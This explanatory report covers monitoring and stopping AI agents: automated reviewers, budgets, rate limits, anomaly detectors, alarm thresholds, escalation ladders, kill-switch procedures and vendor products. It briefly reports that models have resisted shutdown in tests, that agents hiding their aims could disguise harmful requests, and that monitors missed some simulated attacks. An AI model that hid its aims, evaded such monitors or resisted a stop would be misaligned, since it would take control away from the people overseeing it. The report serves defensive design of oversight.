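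In the March test, a Claude reviewer stopped about 83% of the 52 cases of overreach, all of which were Claude's own mistakes. This is some evidence that the two models do not share most of the known faults, but the sample could not include faults that nobody noticed.

Using a reviewer from another company might reduce the overlap, although models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, as the agent, so the combination is technically possible.

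Outside researchers can study Auto-review more easily than auto mode because only Auto-review's code is public. *Ajar* (2026) therefore had to test auto mode inside Claude Code and could measure the reviewer's decisions only on actions that Claude agreed to propose. This makes it harder to separate the reviewer's judgment from the agent's.

Neither reviewer is enough against an agent that hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Anthropic says its reviewer can still stop a deceptive agent if the action itself breaks a rule. Both companies recommend also monitoring the agent's reasoning.

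### Wider use and central settings

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. After the August change in Claude Code, Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Administrators of large business accounts would receive an email before the change reached their accounts. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Organisations with special settings for US health-privacy law still started with manual approval.

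The published error rates come from Claude Code, where the reviewer mostly checks commands and network access. In an app that sends emails, the reviewer would have to check other things, such as whether a message is suitable for its recipient, so the rates may not apply.

Some users already keep such actions out of auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, gives two examples. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each step himself when the agent works on live systems.

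Gusto also found a refusal in about 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. That figure alone does not show that the reviewer stopped anything dangerous. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one mistaken refusal.

Administrators can set rules for the whole company that employees cannot remove. The rules differ in how firmly they bind:

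| Central setting | Effect | What can defeat or override it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off auto mode | employees cannot select it | a change by an administrator |
| Deny rule | Claude Code blocks a matching action before review | a few exceptions for installed extensions |
| Ask rule | a person must approve a matching action | a careless approval |
| Hard deny | the reviewer blocks any action that fits a description | a failure to recognise the action |
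| Soft deny | the reviewer blocks the action unless there is an exception or specific consent | the user's instruction, or an exception added by an employee |

Anthropic explains that an employee can add a personal exception that overrides the company's soft deny, so a soft deny is unsuitable for a strict policy. An administrator who replaces the built-in list of soft denies, instead of adding to it, removes the standard protection against force pushes and changes to live systems.

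Companies can also list the code repositories, storage and internal services that the reviewer should trust. This reduces mistaken refusals, but each addition gives the agent another place to send data, so the list should be as specific as possible. These settings have no effect in a file inside the project, because otherwise anyone who could change the project's code could also loosen its controls.

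## Automatic limits, pauses and the choice of threshold

Circuit breakers and other automatic limits act on patterns across many actions, such as the accounts agent's 40 payments of €4,900 to one supplier in an hour. They need little staff time because nobody has to judge each payment, but a busy day of legitimate payments can also trigger them.

### Budgets for money, tokens and time

The accounts agent spends money on payments to suppliers and on the use of its model, which providers usually charge for by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending on models. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. The wider collection of 110 reports includes requests for missing budget features. Its largest group (27) involved retry loops, where an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. Khan searched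 for projects with such problems, so the collection does not show how common they are.

Anthropic's software for building agents lets a developer cap the number of turns and the spending. Without a cap, the agent continues until the model ends the run. Anthropic says the spending cap doesn't count what a resumed session spent earlier, and that clearing the conversation resets the budget. If the accounts agent starts afresh every hour with a $5 budget, it can spend $40 in an eight-hour day, so a daily limit needs a separate program that adds up the spending from all the runs.

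A cap on steps is a poor substitute for a cap on spending, because one step can cost far more than another. In Khan's tests, step limits let agents overshoot a small spending cap by up to 1,395%. Programs that checked spending after each call did better, although each let through one call that broke the cap.

The alternative is to reserve the highest possible cost before each call, refuse the call if the remaining budget cannot cover it, and return the unused part afterwards. This kept spending under the cap in Khan's tests, but the default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, so an agent may have to stop with money left. The method is also less reliable for models that bill for hidden reasoning, because the usual limit on response length does not cover that reasoning.

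Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend together if they all check the balance before any of them has paid. This happened in all 30 of Khan's test runs without a lock on the balance, and in none of the 30 with one.

A time limit catches an agent that is stuck but spending little. If an invoice normally takes seconds to process, an agent that has worked on one for 20 minutes probably needs attention. The clock should stop while the agent waits for a person's approval, or a slow supervisor will cause the run to fail.

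When an agent runs out of budget, its software needs to signal to other programs that the work is unfinished. Docker's agent software records "budget_exceeded" as the reason the run ended, along with the limit that the agent crossed. Without such a signal, an accounts department might assume that an agent had paid every invoice when it had stopped partway through.

### Rate limits and loops

A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by a Microsoft employee writing as mosiddi (2026), gives an example of 100 tool calls a minute. If the accounts agent needs four calls per payment, it could still make 1,500 payments an hour under that limit, six times its normal rate. The company would do better to limit the payments themselves, say to 400 an hour.

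Suppose 600 invoices an hour then arrive for three hours at the end of the month. If the software delays payments above the limit, 600 are still waiting after the three hours, and the last goes out an hour and a half late. If the software instead pauses the agent at 400, all payments stop until someone restarts it. Delaying the excess is therefore better when a burst may be legitimate, and the company can raise the limit in advance for days it knows will be busy.

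The simplest loop detector flags a tool call repeated several times in a row with the same arguments. It misses an agent that changes a detail each time, so a second limit can cap consecutive tool calls whatever they contain. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks meant to run up an agent's bill, tests caps of 3, 5 and 10 consecutive turns with tool calls. If the accounts agent makes its four calls one after another, a cap of 3 would interrupt every payment.

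The same study also limits how fast the text sent to the model can grow. Each request includes the conversation so far, so the company pays for one very long tool result again in every later request. Write *p*₁ for the number of tokens in the first request and Δ*p* for the increase since the previous one. The middle setting raises an alarm if

Δ*p* > 10,000, or Δ*p* > 3*p*₁ and Δ*p* > 2,000.

An increase of 9,500 tokens triggers the alarm if the first request had 3,000 tokens, but not if it had 5,000. The 2,000-token minimum prevents alarms when a very short conversation grows to an ordinary length.

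### Departures from normal behaviour

Fixed limits don't account for what is normal for a particular supplier or task. A baseline describes the agent's usual behaviour, calculated from past traces. If a supplier normally receives four payments a week, 40 in an hour would stand out even if the total stayed below every fixed limit.

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a program that learns which groups of steps regularly occur together and flags runs that break the pattern. On the paper's own benchmark, the program detected anomalies more accurately than five general-purpose language models. Its score depends partly on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision falls when real problems are rarer, so a good score on a benchmark with many anomalies may not hold for an agent that makes one bad payment in a thousand.

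### Predicting a violation with ProbGuard

ProbGuard tries to act before an agent breaks a rule. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe situation and the yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
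2. The software records past runs and counts how often the robot moves from each state to each other state. In the example, it went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%.
3. It adds one to the count for every possible move, so that a move missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.
4. During a new run, it finds the current state and calculates the probability that the robot will never reach the unsafe one.
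5. If that probability falls below a threshold, it either stops the robot or adds a warning to the model's instructions and lets it plan again.

Wang and Wei tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, learning from 30 runs of each task.

| Response | Acts when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
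| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and plan again | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest stop prevented most unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warnings let the agent complete far more tasks but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. The model can ignore warnings, so they suit an agent that makes mistakes better than one that an attacker controls.

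The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. At 0.5 the false-positive rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%.

Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks would need at least 530. The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, and it does not update its probabilities while the agent is working. Records of an agent's ordinary work may be of little use in predicting what it would do under an attacker's instructions.

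### When to act

A company can choose a threshold by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *C* the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and *L* the loss prevented by acting when something is. *L* is a net figure, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. Acting wrongly costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and failing to act costs *pL*. The company should act when

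*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Suppose that holding a good payment costs €20 in staff time and delay, and holding a bad one saves €3,000. Holding a payment is then worthwhile if the probability that it is bad exceeds 20/3,020, or about 0.7%. If needlessly stopping the whole agent, which is more disruptive, costs €10,000 and a necessary stop saves €40,000, the threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 20%. Evidence that justifies holding a payment may therefore not justify stopping the agent.

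ProbGuard's threshold is a probability of staying safe, so the equivalent settings are 0.993 for holding the payment and 0.8 for stopping the agent. At a setting of 0.3, ProbGuard intervenes only when harm is more than 70% likely, which makes sense only if a needless intervention is more than twice as bad as the harm. That is hard to defend when a car is about to crash. Wang and Wei favour 0.3 because it avoided false alarms, and they attribute some of the alarms at higher settings to errors in the learned model. The model's estimates are probably too rough to use directly in the formula.

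Many detectors produce a score that is not a probability. A company can convert it to one by checking how many past alarms in the same range of scores were real. If 10 of 60 were real, the estimate is 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 28%. That is clearly high enough to justify holding a payment, but it may not be high enough to justify stopping the agent.

The formula also assumes that the company must act now or accept the loss. If a phone call could settle the matter before the next payment goes out, waiting may be better than either choice. Some losses, such as injury or the release of medical records, are hard to express in euros, so a company may forbid the action whatever the calculated threshold.

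### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 2 of the day's 2,000 payments are wrong, and a detector has the error rates that Anthropic reported for its automated reviewer in March: 0.4% of harmless actions blocked and 83% of harmful ones caught. On an average day it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong payments | 1.66 | 0.34 | 2 |
| Correct payments | 7.99 | 1,990.01 | 1,998 |
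| **Total** | **9.65** | **1,990.35** | **2,000** |

Only 1.66 of the 9.65 alarms are real, about one in six. A detector that correctly clears 99.6% of harmless payments still raises mostly false alarms, because harmless payments far outnumber harmful ones.

Each flagged payment has a 17% chance of being wrong, well above the 0.7% threshold for holding it. Holding all of them would cost about €160 a day in needless delays and save about €5,000. But 17% is below the 20% threshold for stopping the agent, and on these figures stopping it at every alarm would cost about €1,400 more than it saved. The chance that the agent will go on to cause a €40,000 loss is presumably lower than the chance that one payment is wrong, so stopping it would save even less than these figures suggest.

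Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* found that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that look for rare computer intrusions. The same is true in the payment example. Catching every wrong payment would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-positive rate and keeping detection at 83% would raise it to 29%.

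A second check can help more than either improvement. Suppose it is ten times as likely to flag a wrong payment as a correct one. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, a payment flagged by both is wrong about two times in three. That figure would be lower if the two checks shared faults, as an agent and its automated reviewer can.

### A ladder of responses

Because cheap responses need less evidence, a company can start with a mild one and go further as the evidence grows. For the accounts agent, the steps might be:

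| Response | Trigger | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **More logging:** keep complete emails and model responses | a supplier's weekly total is 20% above its recent average | the software, after a normal week |
| **Read-only access:** the agent can read the supplier file but not change it | two attempts in a day to pay an account that is not in the file | the accounts supervisor |
| **Approval for every action:** a person checks each payment | payments to one supplier pass €25,000 in an hour | the accounts supervisor |
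| **Pause:** the software holds all tool calls and saves the agent's work | payments to one supplier pass €50,000 in an hour, or the detector raises six alarms in an hour | the accounts manager, after finding the cause |
| **Stop:** the company ends the run and withdraws the agent's access | signs that an outsider controls the agent | the security team and the accounts manager together, after tests |

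The limit of six alarms allows for the detector's normal mistakes. The detector raises about 1.2 alarms an hour on average, so if the alarms were independent, six would occur in the same hour by chance about once every 650 hours, or 80 working days.

A designer can require approval without replacing the agent's model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something a designer can set separately from ability, for instance by making a capable agent consult its user before each action. But at two minutes per payment, one person can review only 30 an hour, while the agent proposes 250. Requiring approval therefore works for a short investigation or a single supplier, but if it goes on all day, most payments are held up and the reviewer gets tired.

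Microsoft's toolkit automates much of such a ladder. An agent with a trust score below 400 out of 1,000 can only read and must work in a sandbox. The score falls over time unless the agent keeps behaving well. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit restricts the agent until it recovers. According to mosiddi, companies can change the score limits, but the post includes no measurements of how well they work.

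The 1% rule would allow the accounts agent 20 violations a day, however large the payments. The falling score could also lock out an honest agent that works only at the end of the year. Automatic recovery is risky too, since an agent with read-only access cannot make bad payments and the restriction alone may improve its record. Software should therefore be able to tighten access automatically, but a person should decide when to loosen any restriction beyond the mildest.

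The person who decides whether a paused agent may continue does not have to be its user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then examines the work and may let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This is sensible when the user is a researcher who understands the task, but an employee waiting for an agent to pay their expenses has a reason to let it continue even if the alarm was justified.

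### Drift, old thresholds and too many alarms

If an alarm's baseline updates itself, an agent's behaviour can gradually worsen without triggering the alarm. Suppose a company compares each week's payments to a supplier with the average of the previous four weeks, and the alarm sounds if they are more than 20% higher. If a dishonest supplier increases its invoices by 5% a week, payments will always be about 13% above that average, so the alarm will never sound. After a year, the weekly payments will be more than 12 times as large. Also comparing payments with a fixed baseline approved by a person would catch this in the fourth week.

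Fixed baselines go out of date, too. A new version of the agent may combine several lookups into one call, or the company may gain 100 suppliers. The old thresholds then raise false alarms or miss real problems. After such a change, the company can run the limits for a few days without enforcing them and compare the results with those from before the change, while keeping the hard caps on money in force.

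OpenAI called the first version of its monitor "deliberately conservative" and later adjusted it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI had replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It would be good to repeat such a replay after every adjustment, because a looser threshold will always look better if only interruptions are counted.

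The number of alarms also grows with the number of agents. Fifty agents like the accounts agent would raise about 480 alarms a day, and investigating them at five minutes each would take 40 hours. A lecture from UT Austin warns that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that use waiting times to decide when to respond. A company could automatically hold each flagged payment and call a person only if the supplier's details fail a second check.

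### Gradual restriction or an immediate stop

Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, argues that companies should usually reduce an agent's access in steps. If an agent that handles patient referrals stops suddenly, the referrals stop too, and someone may have to finish them by hand at three in the morning. He suggests first removing access to the most sensitive systems, then adding read-only limits and approvals while people investigate. Olivier writes for Cerbos, which sells access-control software, but the disruption he describes is real, and *C* in the formula represents it.

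His case is strongest for drift, where the agent has strayed from its task and nobody is trying to exploit it. He accepts that a compromised agent needs a different response. The trade publication TechTarget likewise recommends limited measures for small faults and a hard stop when preventing immediate damage matters more than avoiding disruption. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* reports that Berkeley's Agentic AI Profile, a set of recommendations, calls for more automation, with thresholds triggering emergency shutdowns and manual shutdown as a last resort.

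Gradual restriction is dangerous when an agent has been hijacked, because the attacker can use whatever access remains. Read-only access still lets them copy the supplier file if the agent has any way to send data out, and each new restriction gives them reason to hurry. If the attacker sends €4,900 every 14 seconds, a ten-minute investigation allows about 42 payments, worth roughly €206,000. If stopping the agent costs €10,000, the net saving is about €196,000 and the threshold falls from 20% to about 5%.

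The hospital's threshold may be different. If a sudden stop costs €100,000 in delayed care when it is a mistake and prevents a net loss of €200,000 when it is needed, stopping the agent makes sense only if the probability that the stop is needed is above 33%. The hospital can lower that threshold by preparing staff or a second system to take over the referrals, which makes a mistaken stop less costly.

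## How a running agent is stopped

A company that suspects an outsider has taken over its agent has to stop everything the agent has set in motion. An accounts agent, for example, may already have started sub-agents on other computers, logged in to the bank and queued payments. In *AI Agent Kill Switches*, an article for the vendor Waxell, Kelly compares stopping an agent to a distributed transaction, an operation that several systems must each complete. If any system fails to complete it, part of the agent keeps working.

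The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes a similar view in interim advice of 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent at any time. The NCSC warns that ending the AI process may not be enough, so organisations should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and break its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

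### The steps of a full stop

| Step | What happens if the company leaves it out |
|---|---|
| End the agent's process | the agent keeps making payments |
| Stop sub-agents and background programs | a sub-agent goes on changing suppliers' account numbers |
| Withdraw credentials | anyone who has copied them can still log in |
| Cut network and model access | a missed sub-agent keeps choosing new actions, and a leftover program keeps sending data out |
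| Cancel queued work | payments that were already waiting go out |
| Block relaunch | the scheduler starts the agent again the next morning |
| Preserve evidence | nobody can establish which payments were bad or how the attacker got in |
| Repair the effects | the fraudster keeps the money, and false account numbers stay in the supplier file |

The operating system can end a process (a running program) whatever the model produces. Typing "stop" into the conversation is much weaker, because it only adds text to the model's input. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, so the kill switch has to be outside the agent's reach. The NCSC also advises against relying on prompts alone.

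Stopping the main agent may leave its sub-agents running as separate processes on other machines. A company can find them if each trace records the parent agent, but a background program or a job scheduled for midnight may not appear in any trace. According to a Reuters report of 23 November 2026, carried by the Hindustan Times, US banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it has created. The report relies mainly on unnamed banking and industry sources.

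The NCSC lists several kinds of credentials an agent can hold, including API keys (passwords for programs), OAuth grants (permission for one service to use a person's account on another), SSH keys (for logging in to remote computers) and logins that are still open. If several agents share a credential, withdrawing it stops all of them. Colby Callahan's *kill switches for autonomous ai agents*, an article on a personal website, therefore recommends that operators also be able to stop one agent at a time. Blocking an agent's own account is not enough if the agent has also obtained an employee's password. Banks are studying how to detect an agent that uses a human employee's credentials, according to the Reuters report.

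An agent needs its model to choose each step, so cutting off the model prevents even a sub-agent that the company has overlooked from producing another tool call. An ordinary program that the agent wrote earlier can run without the model, so the company has to cut the network as well. Even then, the program can delete files on its own computer. If the company runs the model on its own servers, the agent may still be able to reach it after the internet connection is closed, so someone has to disconnect the model separately.

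Queued work is easy to forget because the agent has already finished with it. In the earlier month-end example, 600 payments were waiting to go out at 400 an hour. If the company shut down the agent but left the queue alone, the payment software would keep sending money for an hour and a half. Most of those payments may be legitimate, so it is better to freeze the queue, check it and cancel only the bad ones.

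Companies often use software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. This software will treat a deliberate stop as a crash unless someone has recorded that it was deliberate. A company can mark the agent as stopped in its registry and have the launch software check the registry before starting a copy. The block should also cover other versions of the agent, since a well-meaning employee might start last month's version.

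The first step, ending the process, erases any evidence held in its memory. Staff can instead use the operating system to suspend the process and copy its memory before ending the process, but this is worth doing only once payments are blocked. Other evidence includes the agent's trace and the logs of network traffic and access, which the NCSC says organisations should protect and, where possible, make impossible to alter.

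Repairing the damage can take much longer than stopping the agent. Besides asking the bank to recall the money, the supervisor has to reverse any changes to the supplier file. If one false account number remains there, a clerk who pays the next invoice by hand will send that payment to the fraudster even though the agent is off.

The table's order suits people working by hand, but software can start most of the steps at the same time. For the accounts agent, the most urgent step is usually to have the payment software reject its requests, which takes effect before anyone has found the sub-agents.

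### Payments made during the delay

Suppose an outsider takes control of the accounts agent at 14:00. An alarm sounds five minutes later, and the accounts manager takes another ten minutes to decide to stop the agent. At 14:15 the manager withdraws the agent's access in the company's login system, but the bank keeps accepting payments from the agent until 15:15.

The bank does so because of the access token, a digital pass that the login system issues and the agent shows with each request. Many systems check only that the token is genuine and has not expired. They don't ask the login system whether someone has withdrawn it since. If *r* is the number of payments per minute, the number that go out is

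*N* = *r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time for access to lapse)

= (250 ÷ 60) × (5 + 10 + 60) ≈ 310.

At €4,900 each, that comes to about €1.5 million. Changes to the design or to the procedure reduce it by very different amounts:

| Arrangement | Total delay | Payments | Value at €4,900 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token has 60 minutes left | 75 min | about 310 | €1.53 million |
| Token has 30 minutes left | 45 min | about 190 | €0.92 million |
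| Token has 5 minutes left | 20 min | about 83 | €0.41 million |
| Payment software refuses the agent's requests as soon as the manager decides | 15 min | about 63 | €0.31 million |
| Payment software pauses the agent at the alarm, and the manager decides afterwards | 5 min | about 21 | €0.10 million |

In the first row, 80% of the delay comes after the manager decides to stop the agent. Detecting the attack in one minute instead of five would prevent about 17 payments, while closing the payment route immediately would prevent 250. A company that has spent its budget on faster alarms may therefore have shortened the smaller part of the delay.

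The second row is the average for one-hour tokens, if the stop comes at a random point in the token's life. All the rows with a token also assume that the login system refuses to renew it. If the agent can get a new token every hour, its access never lapses.

The last hour matters only if something can still use the token. Even if the manager has also ended the agent's process, a missed sub-agent or an attacker who copied the token might use it. The manager usually won't know whether either exists, so it makes sense to plan for the token being usable for the full hour.

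The NCSC recommends credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. If the lifetime is very short, though, a brief failure of the login system risks halting every agent that needs a new token. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. A stop can then take effect on the agent's next request, because the proxy no longer adds the credential.

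If the agent is merely confused and makes errors at the earlier rate of 2 in 2,000, the 310 payments would include about 0.3 bad ones on average. An hour's delay would then do little harm. The large losses come from a hijacked agent or from a fault that affects every payment.

### Deadlines and running time

A deadline can limit how long people take to decide whether to stop an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, in which a monitoring model reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The default is therefore to pause when the evidence is unclear, although a person still has to do it. OpenAI says it aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

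Thirty minutes would be too long for the accounts agent, which could make 125 payments in that time. A research team may need that much time to understand a long, complicated run. The company should work out its own deadline from how fast its agent acts and how much harm one action can do.

A deadline for stopping an agent helps only if monitoring detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. The attacks were built to be difficult to detect, so ordinary faults may be easier to catch.

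A limit on running time ends a run even if nobody notices a problem. The Reuters report says US banks are limiting how long their own agents can run and how much work they can do. A 30-minute limit would end the accounts agent's run after about 125 payments. The protection is weak if the next run starts automatically with the same inbox, because the agent will read the same hidden instruction again. Each new run should therefore begin with a check, such as comparing the last run's payments with the supplier file.

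Expiring credentials have a similar effect. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends them so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". If a person has to renew the accounts agent's access each morning, the agent stops if they forget, without anyone having to press a kill switch.

### Who has the authority to stop an agent

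Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's advice that teams decide who can stop an agent if something goes wrong before they deploy it. They should also know who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors its behaviour and reviews incidents. Harshil Parikh of the security vendor Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends, and says somebody has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

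For the accounts agent, this could mean that any clerk may hold a payment, the supervisor may stop the agent, and the security officer on duty may stop every agent in the company. None of them should need a second signature, because a mistaken stop only loses some work. Under the earlier ladder of responses, the security team and the accounts manager must agree before the agent is restarted, because a mistaken restart may give an attacker access to the bank account again.

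People will hesitate to use this authority if they expect blame for a false alarm. The threshold for stopping can be as low as a 5% chance of harm, so most stops may prove unnecessary even under a well-chosen rule. Nobody can reliably estimate a 5% chance in the middle of the night, so the company should turn the threshold into written conditions. For example, the rule could be to stop the agent if it pays an account that is not in the supplier file and the supervisor can't explain the payment within five minutes.

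The authority to stop an agent is less useful when nobody who holds it is on duty. If the only person who can stop the accounts agent leaves at six, the agent should probably not run after that. The NCSC suggests that organisations may at first run experiments only during office hours, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

IT Brew asks whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop an agent that is part of a business product. Each can usually perform only some of the steps, because the vendor runs the process and the model while the customer controls the bank login and the supplier file. Waiting for the vendor's help desk adds to the delay in the formula. The customer can withdraw the bank login before calling the vendor, provided someone has already found out where that login is.

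The people who can stop an agent also have to learn that something is wrong, and an outsider may notice first. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to make it easy for others to trace an agent's activity back to its owner, for example by using network addresses that anyone can look up or by adding identifying information to the agent's outgoing messages. If a supplier reports strange emails from an accounts agent, the report should reach someone who can stop the agent, not a general inbox that staff read once a day.

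Whoever stops an agent also has to decide how much else to stop. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found on 28 July that an agent under test had proposed a malicious change to a real public software project. AISI stopped all related evaluations, although the change came from a single run. A broad stop is reasonable when the cause is unknown and may affect other agents. If a company has 50 agents using the same model and instructions, one hijacked agent is a reason to examine the other 49, and perhaps to pause them.

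### Drills and replacement work

A kill switch that nobody has used may fail because an employee has left, a password has changed or the agent has gained a new way to reach the bank. The company can test the switch with a drill on a copy of the accounts agent connected to an imitation bank. The copy should have a sub-agent, a job scheduled for later and some queued payments. Someone presses the switch without warning the people who have to respond, and the company measures how long all activity takes to stop. Records from outside the agent's software are the best evidence, since a forgotten background program would not appear in the agent's log.

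A few successful drills don't show that the switch is reliable. After 20 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if the drills were a fair sample of real emergencies. They usually aren't, because nobody in a drill is trying to defeat the switch. Testing with deliberate attacks can partly fill this gap. Axios reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been repaired.

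The drill should also cover how the agent's work will continue after it is stopped. According to the Reuters report, US banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt them. Stopping a faulty fraud-detection agent without a replacement leaves the bank more exposed to fraud.

The company cannot realistically do all of the accounts agent's work by hand. The agent makes 250 payments an hour, while a clerk who needs five minutes for each can make 12, so matching it would take 21 clerks. The company therefore has to decide which payments cannot wait. If 100 of the day's 2,000 invoices are due that day, two clerks can pay them in a little over four hours and leave the rest for the next day.

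A second agent could take over more of the stopped agent's work, but it shouldn't use the same credentials, supplier file or inbox until someone has checked them. Otherwise it may make the same bad payments. If it runs on the same model, it may also have the fault that led to the stop.

A company without a replacement ready has a strong reason to delay the stop, like the hospital whose referrals depended on its agent.

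### What vendors say their switches do

Several companies sell products for stopping agents or for making them easier to stop. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims or press summaries of those claims, and the articles include no test results.

| Product | What it is said to do | What a buyer should test |
|---|---|---|
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | halts one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs | credentials issued by other systems, and payments already in a queue |
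| Nvidia's Sentry | monitors agents at hardware level and quarantines those that leave their boundaries | sub-agents on other companies' hardware |
| AWS IAM for Agents | gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials | how soon each connected system refuses a withdrawn credential |

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, makes the boldest claim of the three. Axios quotes it as saying the "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The order may hold on every route the product controls, but it can't stop the agent from using a password it has copied from an employee, unless the product also tracks that password. The choice of four levels is still useful, because a company that can stop only its whole account will hesitate to do so over one bad payment.

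Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September, according to IT Brew. An agent that has broken out of its software restrictions may still be unable to change a control in the hardware. But at the hardware level, a payment to a supplier looks much the same as a payment to a fraudster, so the boundaries have to come from rules about content elsewhere.

ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes the launch of the product from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, at the company's annual conference. The product is not a kill switch. Separate identities for sub-agents would let a company withdraw one sub-agent's access and leave the rest alone, which would solve one of the problems above. Companies can do some of this with existing tools. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert tells IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's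 workload its own identity, which they can then revoke through their cloud provider.

Few companies seem to trust their arrangements for stopping an agent. Kelly cites a 2026 survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt in which only 5% of security leaders felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent, and 86% did not enforce access policies for AI identities. Saviynt sells software for managing such identities, so it benefits from an alarming result. The 5% figure also measures only confidence, and some of those leaders may never have tried to contain an agent.

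All of these products apply to agents that the customer runs. The only option for other people's agents is to keep them out, and US banks already block outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls a universal kill switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a partial solution, AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing the authorisation would cut off an AI system's computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to require the technology.

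### Garman's case for putting the switch last

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, thinks the attention to kill switches is misplaced. His essay of 23 November 2026, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, compares a kill switch to a car's emergency brake. Drivers depend on the ordinary brakes, the steering and the suspension, and keep the emergency brake "as a last resort". He argues that AI systems need the same kind of engineering, with controls that work whatever model is running inside them. He thinks an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and in many cases far fewer.

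Garman's reasoning does not require an agent to have bad intentions. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that he compares AI models to water, which finds any crack in a basement without wanting to get in. A model pursuing its objective will likewise go through any gap in its boundaries. He adds that models change so often that their present behaviour is a poor guide to their behaviour in a few months.

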